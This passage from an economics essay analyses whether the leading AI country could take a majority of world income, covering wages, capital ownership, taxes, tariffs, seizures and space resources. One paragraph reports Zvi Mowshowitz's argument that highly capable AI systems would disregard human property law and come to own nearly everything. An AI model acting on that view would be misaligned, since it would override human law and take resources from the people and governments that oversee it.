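The losses depend on the model's assumption that people will not work below a certain wage. Once pay has fallen to that floor, further displacement leaves people without paid work. If wages can instead adjust until everyone has a job, handing more tasks to cheaper agents raises value added at constant prices. Some scenarios show no loss of consumption when the starting wage is well above the floor. Wages seem more likely to hit the floor the more kinds of work AI can do, but the full-employment case may be the better guide for a country that uses agents mainly in accounting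 and customer support.

Dependence on foreign AI agents could also grow. People who no longer do a job lose the skill, and fewer newcomers learn it. Suppose that a job costs 100 when people do it and 10 when an agent does, and that the buyer and seller split the saving equally, so the price is 55. If lost skills mean that people would now cost 150, the price rises to 80 when the contract is renewed. No single firm can prevent this, because the skills are spread across the whole workforce. But if a second supplier offers the same service for 60, the first can't charge 80. The ability to switch suppliers could therefore protect a country even if it could no longer do the work itself.

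### Why poorer countries might gain

The Heckscher–Ohlin model, a standard theory that explains trade by what each country has in abundance, gives a more favourable result. Athey and Scott Morton use a version with two goods, both traded at fixed world prices, as a benchmark before adding their monopolist. In this version, cheaper imported AI always raises national income. If a country buys a million units of AI a year and the price falls by a dollar, its income rises by about a million dollars. However, the wages of either skilled or unskilled workers fall.

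The model also suggests that AI could narrow the wage gap between countries. In the model's simplest form, trade in goods equalises the pay of similar workers everywhere, so rich countries are richer because more of their workers are skilled. For example, a rich country might have 1 million workers, 60 per cent of them skilled, and a poor one 4 million, 20 per cent of them skilled. If skilled workers earn 4 and unskilled workers earn 1, average pay is 2.8 in the rich country and 1.6 in the poor one, and the rich country has 30 per cent of their combined income.

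Now suppose AI does skilled work so cheaply that skilled workers no longer earn more than manual workers, while manual work becomes more valuable because there are many more designs and plans to carry out. If everyone earns 2, average pay is the same in both countries. The outcome then depends on who collects the income from AI.

| | Rich country's income (millions) | Poor country's income (millions) | Rich country's share (per cent) |
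|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.8 | 6.4 | 30 |
| AI sold at cost | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| AI earns as much as all workers, paid to the rich country | 12 | 8 | 60 |

The poor country becomes richer in both cases with AI, but the rich country gains a majority only if its AI suppliers keep prices well above cost. To stop the gap in income per worker from widening, the poor country would need about 59 per cent of the AI income, which it could get only by owning a large part of the industry or taxing it.

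The model's assumptions fit the real world poorly. A bus driver in Zurich earns many times as much as one in Nairobi for similar work, so skill explains only part of the difference between rich and poor countries. The favourable result also requires displaced workers to find other jobs, which is where it conflicts most directly with Levy Yeyati's result. Above all, it requires manual work to stay scarce. If robots became cheap enough to do manual work too, unskilled wages would fall towards the cost of running a robot, and the poor country would need something else to sell, such as minerals or energy.

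## Owning AI capital across borders

If residents of the leading country own foreign factories that use its AI, the country can earn profits as well as fees. Those profits raise its share of world income, though not its share of world output. Foreigners who own shares in the leading country's companies likewise receive part of its gains.

### From output share to income share

Let $s$ be the leader's share of world output, and $\alpha$ the share of income that goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers. Let $f$ be the fraction of foreign capital that the leader's residents own, and $h$ the fraction of the leader's capital that foreigners own. If $\alpha$ is the same everywhere, the leader's share of world income is

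$$s + (1-s)\,\alpha f - s\,\alpha h$$

Suppose the leader produces 40 per cent of world output, its residents own half of all foreign capital, and foreigners own a fifth of the leader's capital. If capital receives 80 per cent of income, the leader's share of world income is 0.4 + 0.24 − 0.064, or about 58 per cent. The second term is profit from abroad, and the third is profit that leaves the country. If capital receives 40 per cent, the leader's share is 0.4 + 0.12 − 0.032, or about 49 per cent. With these holdings, the leader has a majority of world income once capital's share passes about 45 per cent.

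The formula can be simplified. Let $W$ be the share of all the world's capital that the leader's residents own, at home and abroad, which is 62 per cent in the example. The income share then equals

$$(1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha W$$

This is an average of the leader's output share and its ownership share, weighted by labor's and capital's shares of income. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the average approaches the ownership share, regardless of where the factories are.

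| Capital's share of income (per cent) | Ownership needed for half of world income, with 26 per cent of output | The same, with 40 per cent of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 86 | 65 |
| 60 | 66 | 57 |
| 80 | 56 | 53 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |

Automation would make a majority of world income easier to reach, but even in the last row, the leading country's residents would have to own half the world's capital.

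### Who would end up owning the capital

In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that automation would both raise capital's share of income and concentrate its ownership. Owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of income in rich countries. As capital accumulates, wages rise and the return on each machine falls, because a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. If robots can do all the work, extra machines stay useful however many there are, and nearly all income goes to their owners.

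If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, ownership shares would stay fixed. But the rich have tended to save more, and they can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors. The share of American corporate capital held by private firms rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology whose value outsiders find hard to judge. They conclude that wealth would become concentrated among those who start rich, save almost everything and take enough risk to grow their wealth without going bankrupt.

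The argument that people and families who reinvest more of their income from capital come to own a growing share of it also applies to countries. Suppose that the leading country's residents own 26 per cent of the world's capital and reinvest 90 per cent of what it earns, while everyone else reinvests 60 per cent. The leading country's residents would own half of the world's capital after about 72 years if the return were 5 per cent a year, and after about 20 years if it were 20 per cent.

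The leader in AI need not be the country that saves most. A follower that saves more could gain ownership in the same way by holding shares in the leader's companies, though a small country would need a long time. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has about $2 trillion, or 0.5 per cent of the world's productive capital, which Davidson values at $400 trillion. If everyone earned 20 per cent a year, and the fund reinvested 90 per cent of its returns while everyone else reinvested 60 per cent, the fund would own half of the world's productive capital in about 101 years.

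The gap in income from property has narrowed recently. In *Capitalization of the World*, Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026) study household surveys from 51 countries with 58 per cent of the world's people. They find that the top 1 per cent's share of this income fell from 64 per cent in 2000 to 53 per cent in 2020, mainly because Chinese households acquired capital. Surveys miss much of what the rich earn, but the decline remains after the researchers adjust for this and add billionaires' wealth.

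However, Chinese households could build up savings because they earned wages. Under full automation, people without assets would have no wages to save, and 58 per cent of the people in the study had no income from property in 2020.

### Two replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. He points out that this would require an extreme condition, either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital grows without limit. For capital to grow without limit, the return on one more machine must always exceed what savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3 per cent a year, plus the value the machine loses. AI hardware may lose 30 per cent of its value a year as better models replace it, so the return would have to stay above 33 per cent forever. If it fell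 below that, capital would stop accumulating, perhaps with its share at 70 or 80 per cent.

The 33 per cent hurdle is less demanding than it looks, because hardware becomes obsolete this fast only while the same money buys much better machines each year. Albrecht's objection also makes little difference to a leader's chance of a majority. In the example where the leader's residents own 62 per cent of the world's capital, they receive 62 per cent of world income if all income goes to capital, and the leader's share is 55 per cent if 70 per cent does.

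Obsolescence affects which assets are worth owning. If a data centre's equipment loses 30 per cent of its value each year, it is worth a sixth of its original value after five years. A foreign investor who bought a data centre would have to keep buying new chips to remain an owner of AI, but a company that reinvests its profits would buy them on its shareholders' behalf.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but rejects the assumptions. Trammell and Patel assume that people still own the capital, can manage it sensibly and live under governments that respect property on any scale. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems may own property, they will be the best investors and end up with nearly everything. Even if they may not, he sees no reason for systems far more capable than people to honour human property law.

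This objection is more damaging than Albrecht's because it applies to $W$ itself. Ownership abroad depends even more on law than ownership at home, since the owner relies on another country's courts. Mowshowitz's doubts matter less, though, if AI has taken over most work but governments still control it. An income majority could arise under those conditions well before the distant future that Trammell and Patel describe.

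### Who owns what today

Foreigners currently own far more in the United States than Americans own abroad, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *International Investment Position* (2026). The figures for shares come from the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026) and *Preliminary Annual Report on U.S. Portfolio Holdings of Foreign Securities* (2026).

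| Holdings | Date | $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| American shares owned by foreigners | June 2025 | 19.9 |
| Foreign shares owned by Americans | December 2025 | 15.2 |
| All foreign claims on the United States | June 2026 | 69.4 |
| All American assets abroad | June 2026 | 47.0 |

The difference between the last two rows, $22.4 trillion, equals about 70 per cent of a year's American output. These values are uncertain. In *U.S. International Transactions and Investment Position, 1st Quarter 2026 and Annual Update* (2026), BEA cut its estimate of the gap at the end of 2025 from $27.5 trillion to $21.9 trillion after changing its methods and data.

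Despite this gap, the United States makes almost no net payments to the rest of the world. Its income from abroad exceeded its payments by $3.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and was slightly below them in the first quarter of 2026. American assets abroad must therefore earn about one and a half times the return that foreigners earn in the United States. One reason is that shares make up 79 per cent of the foreign securities Americans hold, but only 56 per cent of the American securities foreigners hold. For now, the country's share of world income is almost the same as its share of world output.

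Americans already own parts of the AI supply chain abroad. Their holdings include $668 billion of shares in Taiwan, home to TSMC, $598 billion in the Netherlands, home to ASML, and $360 billion in South Korea, home to the memory maker SK Hynix. But they own little of China's economy, which is the most likely to rival their own. Their direct holdings of mainland Chinese shares are only $300 billion. They own another $2.5 trillion of shares registered in the Cayman Islands, where several large Chinese internet companies are based, but so are investment funds.

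Foreign governments have bought stakes in American AI companies that were still private. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Two months later, MGX and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman joined a $6 billion round for xAI, and in 2025 Qatar's fund and Singapore's GIC invested in Anthropic. Each round had many other investors, so these stakes are small. The Japanese company SoftBank owned much more, about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025.

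Other investors may find it easier to buy in as AI companies go public. In Patel's June 2026 interview, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell presented private ownership as a smaller concern than the essay did. He noted that private companies made up well under 20 per cent of the market value of larger American firms, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares before long, which Anthropic has since done.

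### How foreign owners share the leader's gains

Foreigners owned 18.3 per cent of American shares in June 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2008. In the year to June 2025, the value of their holdings rose by $2.98 trillion. Higher prices accounted for $2.24 trillion of that, and new purchases for most of the rest. So when American companies become more valuable, nearly a fifth of the gain goes to people and governments in other countries.

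The share of the leader's capital that foreigners own matters more as the leader grows. Suppose the United States produced 99 per cent of world output, capital received 80 per cent of income, and foreigners still owned 18 per cent of American capital. The rest of the world would produce 1 per cent of output but receive about 15 per cent of income. With the same capital share of income, a leader producing 70 per cent of output would receive only 42 per cent of world income if foreigners owned half of its capital and its residents owned nothing abroad.

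National accounts would not show all of foreign shareholders' gains. When a foreigner owns less than a tenth of a company, statisticians count only the dividends as income of the shareholder's country. They count retained profits as income of the country where the company is based. An AI company that reinvested all its profits could therefore make these shareholders very rich without adding to their countries' recorded income.

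The gains would also spread unevenly. Investors in advanced economies hold $26.4 trillion of American securities, while those in emerging economies hold $4.7 trillion. Much of the emerging-economy total consists of safe assets held by governments and central banks. American Treasury bonds, for example, pay the agreed interest however much AI companies earn.

Trammell therefore advises poorer countries to buy broad holdings of shares now, either through a sovereign fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. Even small savings could earn substantial income if returns rose. A country with foreign shares worth half a year's national income would earn the equivalent of 2.5 per cent of national income from them at a 5 per cent return, and 15 per cent at a 30 per cent return. But many poor countries have little to invest beyond their currency reserves, which they keep in safe assets so that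 they can pay for imports in a crisis.

Knowing which shares to buy is also hard. Patel doubts that a fund of large American companies would be enough, since the gains might go to a few firms outside it. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, notes that most of the gains from electricity went to the firms and households that used it, while the profits from social media went to the platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, perhaps because open models stay only months behind the leading ones, almost any broad holding of shares would capture the gains. But the country that developed the AI would then have much less to collect from abroad.

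### Britain in 1913

No country has relied on owning assets abroad as heavily as Britain did before the First World War. The economist Herbert Feis put its overseas investments in 1913 at about £3.8 billion, more than 1.5 times its annual output and around two-fifths of all foreign investment in the world. Some later historians argue for a lower total. American assets abroad are now about as large relative to output, but the United States has even larger foreign liabilities, while Britain's were comparatively small.

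These investments earned Britain, the largest foreign investor in history, about £200 million in 1913, or 9 per cent of what it produced at home. Britain's share of world output was 8.3 per cent on Maddison's figures, so income from abroad raised its share of world income to about 9 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point.

Britain's gain was small because it owned only a small part of the capital outside its borders, even after half a century of investing abroad on a large scale. If capital received a third of income everywhere, the formula implies that Britain owned about 2.5 per cent of foreign capital. Even if capital had received 80 per cent of income, the same holdings would have added less than 2 percentage points to Britain's share.

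British investors had mostly bought bonds, largely those of railways and governments. When the American economy grew far beyond Britain's, British bondholders received only the interest they had agreed on, and the gains from that growth went to the owners of American companies.

Britain lost much of this wealth by spending it on two world wars. During the first, the government took over investors' dollar securities and sold or borrowed against them to pay for American supplies. Estimates of total sales range from about a tenth to a quarter of Britain's overseas holdings. The Russian revolution also made British loans to Russia worthless. In the second war, Britain sold another £1.1 billion of foreign assets and ended up owing more than £3 billion, much of it to India and Egypt. In 1948 it sold its railways in Argentina to the Argentine government for £150 million and spent most of the money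 on food. Foreign assets were useful in an emergency because Britain could sell them, but selling them meant that it did not remain the world's creditor.

### Could a leader buy the rest of the world?

If capital is spread across countries in the same proportions as output, about $296 trillion of Davidson's $400 trillion is outside the United States. Buying half of that would cost $148 trillion at today's prices, nearly five years of American output. Americans save less than a fifth of their output, so the purchase would take more than 20 years even if they invested nothing at home and foreign capital did not grow.

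Prices would rise during such a purchase, because some owners would sell only for more than the market price. If, for illustration, the price rose by 2 per cent of its starting level for each 1 per cent of foreign capital that Americans bought, the last shares would cost twice as much as the first, and the whole purchase would cost $222 trillion. If a third of foreign capital were not for sale, for instance because governments owned it, Americans would have to buy three-quarters of the rest to own half of all foreign capital.

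Owners would also raise their prices if they expected AI to make their assets more profitable. An asset that pays $D$ a year, with payments growing at rate $g$ and investors requiring a return of $r$, is worth

$$\frac{D}{r-g}$$

A factory that pays 5 a year with no growth is worth 100 if investors require a return of 5 per cent. If its owner expects AI to raise profits by 3 per cent a year, it is worth 250. But rapid growth would probably raise the required return as well. At 8 per cent, the factory with growing profits would be worth only 100, and one whose profits did not grow would be worth about 63. Old assets could therefore become cheap for a leading country with money to spend, although AI would often have made these assets less useful.

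A buyer who pays what an asset is worth does not become richer by buying it. If Americans pay for German factories with shares in AI companies, Americans own more abroad, Germans own more of America, and the American share of the world's capital stays the same. The leading country gains only if its buyers know something the sellers don't. They might buy cheaply in the months before others understood what the country's AI could do, but purchases of tens of trillions of dollars would be hard to hide.

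If growth were fast, financing new capital would matter more than buying existing capital. If the world's capital grew by 30 per cent a year, today's capital would make up only about 7 per cent of the total after ten years. Investors in new factories would pay what it costs to build them and would not have to persuade anyone to sell. The leader's share of the world's capital would then move towards its share of the world's saving.

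Current saving rates favour China. It produces 17 per cent of world output and saves 40 per cent of that, which is more in total than the United States saves by producing 26 per cent and saving 20 per cent. The United States also borrowed a net $209 billion from abroad in the first quarter of 2026. An American majority would require AI companies to earn enough to reverse this and to reinvest most of their profits. That could happen, because retained profits count as national saving, but foreign shareholders would own part of what those companies built.

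## Taxes, capital controls and seizure as defences

If American companies came to own much of the world's automated industry, or to supply most of its AI labour, other governments would still make the law where those companies earn their money. They could seize the factories, tax the earnings or block the purchases without using force against the United States.

### Mexico's oil in 1938

On 18 March 1938, President Lázaro Cárdenas announced on the radio that Mexico was taking over the property of 17 British and American oil companies, after months of dispute between the companies and their workers. That night, AP put the companies' investments at $400 million.

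The companies campaigned for a boycott of Mexican oil, and Britain and Mexico broke off diplomatic relations. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, sent a note saying the United States would stop buying Mexican silver. According to the US State Department, he backed down after the Treasury objected, but EBSCO's *Mexico Nationalizes Foreign Oil Properties* counts the loss of these sales, worth about $30 million a year, among Mexico's heaviest costs. Cárdenas had promised to raise oil exports from 60,000 barrels a day to 200,000, but they fell to about 45,000, as Time reported, while monthly operating costs rose by half.

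Mexico agreed in 1942 to pay the American companies about $29 million and in 1947 to pay the British companies $130 million, together 40 per cent of the value AP had reported. But Maurer (2011), in *The Empire Struck Back*, finds that the companies received more than their assets were worth, so the first reports must have greatly overstated the value. He also finds that neither oil workers' wages nor the government's oil revenue rose after the seizure. Mexico did gain control of its oil industry, which it kept in state hands for the rest of the century.

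A government that pays full compensation has in effect forced a sale. On the day of the seizure, the leading country's share of the world's capital doesn't change, because its investors now hold money instead of factories. The host gains only if the assets later earn more than the price allowed for. Suppose a factory cost 100 to build and is worth 250 because its owners expect AI to raise its profits. Compensation at cost transfers 150 to the host, while compensation at market value transfers nothing. In a similar dispute, the oil companies in Mexico wanted to be paid for the oil still in the ground, but Mexico said they had never owned it.

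### When the supplier can switch the asset off

The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why governments often turn on foreign investors they once courted. Before a company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the government has to offer good terms. Once the company has put its money into a mine or an oil field, it can't move it, and the government can demand more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

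Suppose a mine costs 100 to build, earns 30 a year from ore and costs 5 a year to run, and that investors need a return of 15 a year to build it. Before they build, the host can charge them at most 10 a year in tax. Afterwards they will keep the mine open for anything above its running costs, so the host can charge almost 25. If they could sell the equipment abroad for 60, they would need about 9 a year to stay, and the host could charge at most 16.

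AI hardware is closer to the last case. Chips are easy to ship and quickly become obsolete, so the host country soon needs the investor to invest again. A government that raises taxes on a data centre may keep the building but get no new chips.

A company that supplies an AI service over the internet has almost no fixed investment in the country where the service is used, and it can withdraw the service from abroad. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union placed sanctions on Nayara. Microsoft did this even though the refinery was in India and India had no sanctions against the company. It restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

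A host can still seize factories that depend on foreign AI, if it has another AI to run them. Suppose a robot factory earns 25 a year with the leader's AI, 15 with the best open model and nothing without AI. By seizing it, the host can get 15 a year, less any compensation. If open models stay half a year behind the leader, seizure remains a substantial threat. It would be almost no threat if the leader's robots could run only on the leader's AI.

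The bargain may shift in the supplier's favour over time, because the loss of skills that Levy Yeyati describes lets the supplier charge more at renewal, even if every firm foresees it. A government could prevent this by having people keep doing some of the work, for instance in its own offices, though that work would cost more in the meantime.

### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax is a levy on a company's revenue from a country's customers. It applies to revenue rather than profit because a multinational can record its profits elsewhere. Since 2019, France has charged 3 per cent on companies with more than €25 million of such revenue in France and €750 million worldwide (Jacobs, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes*). The French tax raised about €680 million in 2023 and Britain's 2 per cent tax raised about £680 million in 2023–24,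 each less than 0.03 per cent of the country's output.

These taxes fall mainly on advertising and online marketplaces, so governments would have to extend them to reach AI labour. They would also have to raise the rates. Even if foreign AI agents took 7 per cent of national income, as in Levy Yeyati's Brazilian example, a 3 per cent tax would bring in only about 0.2 per cent of national income.

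The American response has been out of proportion to the revenue. In June 2026, when French lawmakers were proposing to double the rate, President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that taxed American companies in this way. France sells the United States close to €50 billion of goods a year. Canada dropped its own tax in June 2025, days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. According to Philenews' *Προειδοποίηση Τραμπ*, he also threatened in August 2025 to restrict exports of American technology and semiconductors to countries with such taxes. Those restrictions could hurt a follower that runs its AI on American chips more than a tariff would.

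Trump's power to act on these threats is narrower than it was. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, as Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains. The government now uses Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation, findings and a public hearing. In November it proposed Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies that produce about 65 per cent of output outside the United States, but it cited industrial overcapacity as the reason. Its case against Brazil involves digital policy more directly, and Braumiller Group's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026) lists digital trade and payments among the complaints behind a proposed 10 per cent tariff on Brazilian aircraft.

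In late November 2026, the European Union was still undecided on a tax proposed by António Costa, the president of the European Council. It would apply across the EU to companies with more than €750 million of revenue worldwide and at least €50 million in Europe. All member states would have to agree, and TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports that Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands were reluctant. The US State Department rejected any such tax.

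### Who pays a tax on AI

A tax keeps income at home if the foreign supplier bears it. In Levy Yeyati's bargaining model, a tax on agents at rate $t$ lowers the price the supplier receives to

$$P = \frac{\zeta}{1+t} \times \text{human cost} + (1-\zeta) \times \text{cost of running the agent}$$

As before, $\zeta$ is the supplier's bargaining share. In the table, a job costs 100 when a person does it and 10 when an agent does, and the saving is split equally. The last column applies the same tax to the case where agents take over half of Brazil's local-service tasks, and counts the tax revenue as national income.

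| Tax on agents (per cent) | Supplier receives | Buyer pays | Government collects | Fall in Brazil's income (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 19 |
| 25 | 45 | 56.25 | 11.25 | 16 |
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 11 |

The supplier bears most of the tax because it was charging far more than its costs and would rather earn less on a sale than lose it. Competing suppliers, who already sell at cost, would pass the whole tax on to the buyer. So a tax recovers the most when the supplier has market power, which is also when a country loses the most to foreign AI.

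However, the supplier in the model bargains over one job in one country. A company that sold to a hundred countries might stop serving the first one that imposed a heavy tax, to discourage the others from doing the same.

### Why large buyers gain more from a tariff

Countries can also push down the price of an import when the suppliers compete, if they buy enough of it. A tariff reduces what they buy, the world price falls, and part of the tariff comes out of the foreign sellers' income. The tariff that gains a country the most, if nobody retaliates, is

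$$t^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{e_s+(1-m)\,e_d}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the country's share of world purchases. The supply elasticity $e_s$ is the percentage by which sellers cut production when the price falls by 1 per cent, and $e_d$ is the percentage by which other buyers then increase their purchases. A small buyer gains almost nothing, because sellers turn to other customers as soon as it offers less. The table sets $e_d$ at 1.

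| Share of world purchases (per cent) | Best tariff if $e_s$ = 1 (per cent) | Best tariff if $e_s$ = 10 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 33 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |

If countries bought AI in proportion to their output, the EU would be near the second row, and all countries other than the United States and China would together be just past the third. They would gain far more by setting one tariff than by setting a hundred separate ones. But each member would be tempted to leave the group and buy untaxed AI at the lower world price, and the United States could encourage this by retaliating against one member at a time. The EU's customs union prevents members from undercutting each other's tariffs on goods, but an EU digital tax would need the members' unanimous agreement.

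The second column is probably the better guide to the next few years only if chips stay scarce. Suppliers with a fixed stock of chips would keep selling even at a lower price. Over a longer period they could build fewer data centres, so $e_s$ would be higher and even a worldwide buyers' tariff would gain little.

### Taxing factories that can leave

Governments may find it harder to tax automated factories than to tax sales. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make capital more mobile. Today a factory needs skilled workers nearby, which ties it to particular places, but robots could work anywhere. Investors rarely move old machines, but they can put all their new ones in a country with lower taxes.

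The speed of that shift depends on the return to capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, reinvests all profits in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. At 30 per cent, this takes about 16 months. So a follower that taxed the leader's factories heavily during a boom would have little time to collect.

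Countries could agree on a common tax, but Trammell and Patel see a danger in countries that stay out. Tax havens have small economies today because they have few people, so other countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. If production needed only capital and no labour, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. A country could in this way reach a majority of world output without leading in AI.

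Land and minerals can't leave a country that taxes them, but such a tax can't raise much while natural resources earn so little of the world's income. Customers can't easily leave either, so a supplier can avoid a tax on AI sales only by giving up the market. This is an advantage over taxing AI capital.

### Meta and Manus

Many governments screen foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and China has ordered one such purchase reversed. The founders of Manus, which makes an AI agent, started the company in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025, after raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. That December Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China's main economic planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal, although the buyer was American and the company was registered in Singapore. China's power in this case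 came from its control over the people involved. Officials had summoned two co-founders to Beijing in March and barred them from leaving the country, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

By then Meta had built some of Manus's technology into its own products (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). In June early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). Manus announced its separation in August, and in September the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that it was independent again (*AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*).

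The order kept Manus's future profits from Meta. It did little for China's technical independence, because Manus runs on Western language models. China may also lose some companies as a result. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that Beijing now requires approval for American investment in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, and quotes the consultant Duncan Clark's conclusion that founders who start in China will have to stay there. Some founders will presumably start elsewhere, and the rest will have fewer investors to choose from.

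Controls on money leaving a country keep savings at home for domestic companies to use, but they also make it harder for households to own shares in foreign AI companies. China, for example, lets its citizens convert only $50,000 a year into foreign currency. If American AI pulled far ahead, shares in American AI companies would be Chinese households' main claim on the gains.

### China's closed internet

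The Chinese internet is the best-known case of protection producing domestic rivals. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and in 2010 Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong because it would no longer censor results. Google then had about a third of the Chinese search market, and its rival Baidu took over much of that business. Tencent's WeChat filled the role Facebook might have had, and by 2024 Tencent had annual revenue of about 660 billion yuan ($92 billion). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance now develop their own AI models, financed in part by their protected internet businesses.

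It is hard to say how much of this was due to the blocking, which was mainly for censorship. Baidu was ahead of Google before 2010. Alibaba beat eBay in an open market, and Uber sold its Chinese business to a local rival in 2016. Chinese companies also had some 400 million internet users to sell to in 2010, far more than a company in Malaysia or Chile could reach if its government blocked foreign sites in the same way. Search engines and social networks were also fairly easy to copy, and they ran on chips that China could buy freely.

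China's exclusion of foreign internet companies raised its output more than its income. The South African company Naspers bought 46.5 per cent of Tencent for $32 million in 2001, and Yahoo and SoftBank together owned most of Alibaba for years, so foreign investors collected much of the profit that protection had helped to create. A country behind in AI that wanted to keep both the output and the income would have to finance its AI companies at home, which is easier for a country that saves 40 per cent of its output than for most.

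### When delay pays

A follower that shuts out the leader's AI grows more slowly until it has something as good. Let $\Delta g$ be the growth it gives up each year, and $\varphi$ the share of its income that foreign suppliers would otherwise take for good. If it never makes up the lost growth, exclusion leaves it richer in the end only if it lasts less than

$$T = \frac{-\ln(1-\varphi)}{\Delta g}$$

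| Share of income foreign suppliers would take (per cent) | Growth loss of 5 points a year | Growth loss of 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 4 months |
| 20 | 4.5 years | 9 months |
| 50 | 14 years | 2.3 years |

If a follower needed only to copy the leader's models, it would lag by about half a year, and waiting would make sense in almost every case in the table. It would lose little in the meantime because it could use the best open model. But it also needs chips to run the copy. China is about 26 months behind in compute. If waiting lowered its growth by 30 percentage points, that would be too long unless foreign suppliers would otherwise take nearly half of its income. China would need more than four years to build a chip industry that matches Nvidia's present output, and waiting that long makes sense only if AI adds no more than a few points to growth.

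Excluding foreign AI, even briefly, is worthwhile only if domestic suppliers need the protection. If they can learn while foreign AI is on sale, the country gives up growth for nothing. They may learn faster when it is on sale, because they can use the foreign system, study its answers and find out what customers want. Exclusion helps most when domestic companies could build a good product but could not win their first customers from an established foreign seller.

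The formula overstates the follower's loss from exclusion if catch-up growth continues after automation, because the follower would then recover some of what it lost. If the leader's AI keeps improving faster than the follower's, catching up takes longer and longer, and the formula understates the loss.

If many countries excluded the leader's AI at once, they could bring about the majority they wanted to prevent. If the rest of the world gave up 5 points of growth a year for ten years to keep American AI out, and American growth did not suffer, the American share of world output would rise from 26 to 37 per cent. That is slightly more than the 34 per cent it would reach if every other country lost as much income to American AI agents as Brazil does in Levy Yeyati's example. The United States would probably lose some growth too, because its AI companies would lose most of their customers.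 But a follower worried about its share of world output would usually do better to buy the leader's AI from several suppliers, tax it, and spend the revenue on its own compute.

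## Space resources and the end of technological progress

Once technology stops advancing, followers that have kept building their own AI and compute might learn everything the leader knows. The leader would then keep its majority of world output only if it held most of the land, energy and raw materials. Davidson suggests that it could get enough of them from space.

### What happens when progress stops

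Suppose that a country's output equals its resources multiplied by the quality of its technology. If the leader holds a fraction $R$ of the world's resources and its technology is $a$ times as good as everyone else's, its share of world output is

$$\frac{aR}{aR+1-R}$$

A leader with 25 per cent of resources produces 90 per cent of world output if its technology is 27 times as good as the others'. As the others catch up, its share falls to 25 per cent. This takes 66 years if they grow 5 percentage points a year faster than the leader, and about 11 years if they grow 30 points faster.

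The countries most likely to lead in AI could lose more of their share of world output than that. The United States and China each have 6 to 7 per cent of the world's land, well below their present shares of output.

The leader's final share is different if, at its peak, it claims most of a stock of resources that nobody has used before.

| New resources, as a multiple of the old | Leader's final share if it claims 60 per cent of them | If it claims 90 per cent |
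|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 43 | 58 |
| 10 | 57 | 84 |
| 100 | 60 | 89 |

If the resources in space are large enough, the leader's share of those on Earth hardly affects its share of world output. The leader still produces nearly 90 per cent of world output even after every other country has matched its technology.

### Davidson's resource argument

Sunlight is the largest of these unclaimed resources. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with its own radius $r$, 6,371 kilometres. By the time the light reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius $d$ is 149.6 million kilometres. The fraction that Earth receives is therefore

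$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{r^2}{4d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion, so the Sun emits some 2.2 billion times as much energy as Earth receives.

The argument in Forethought's essay has two forms. In the modest form, each country claims space resources in proportion to its output at the time, so expansion into space can make an existing majority permanent but can't create one. In the stronger form, the first country to move gets a disproportionate share, so a country with 60 per cent of world output might take more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Davidson finds this plausible but leaves the question open. He notes that other countries would have a strong reason to resist if they saw it coming, although the leading country might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

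He also says a leader could grab the high seas and patents. Patents normally expire after 20 years, so they could not support a permanent majority.

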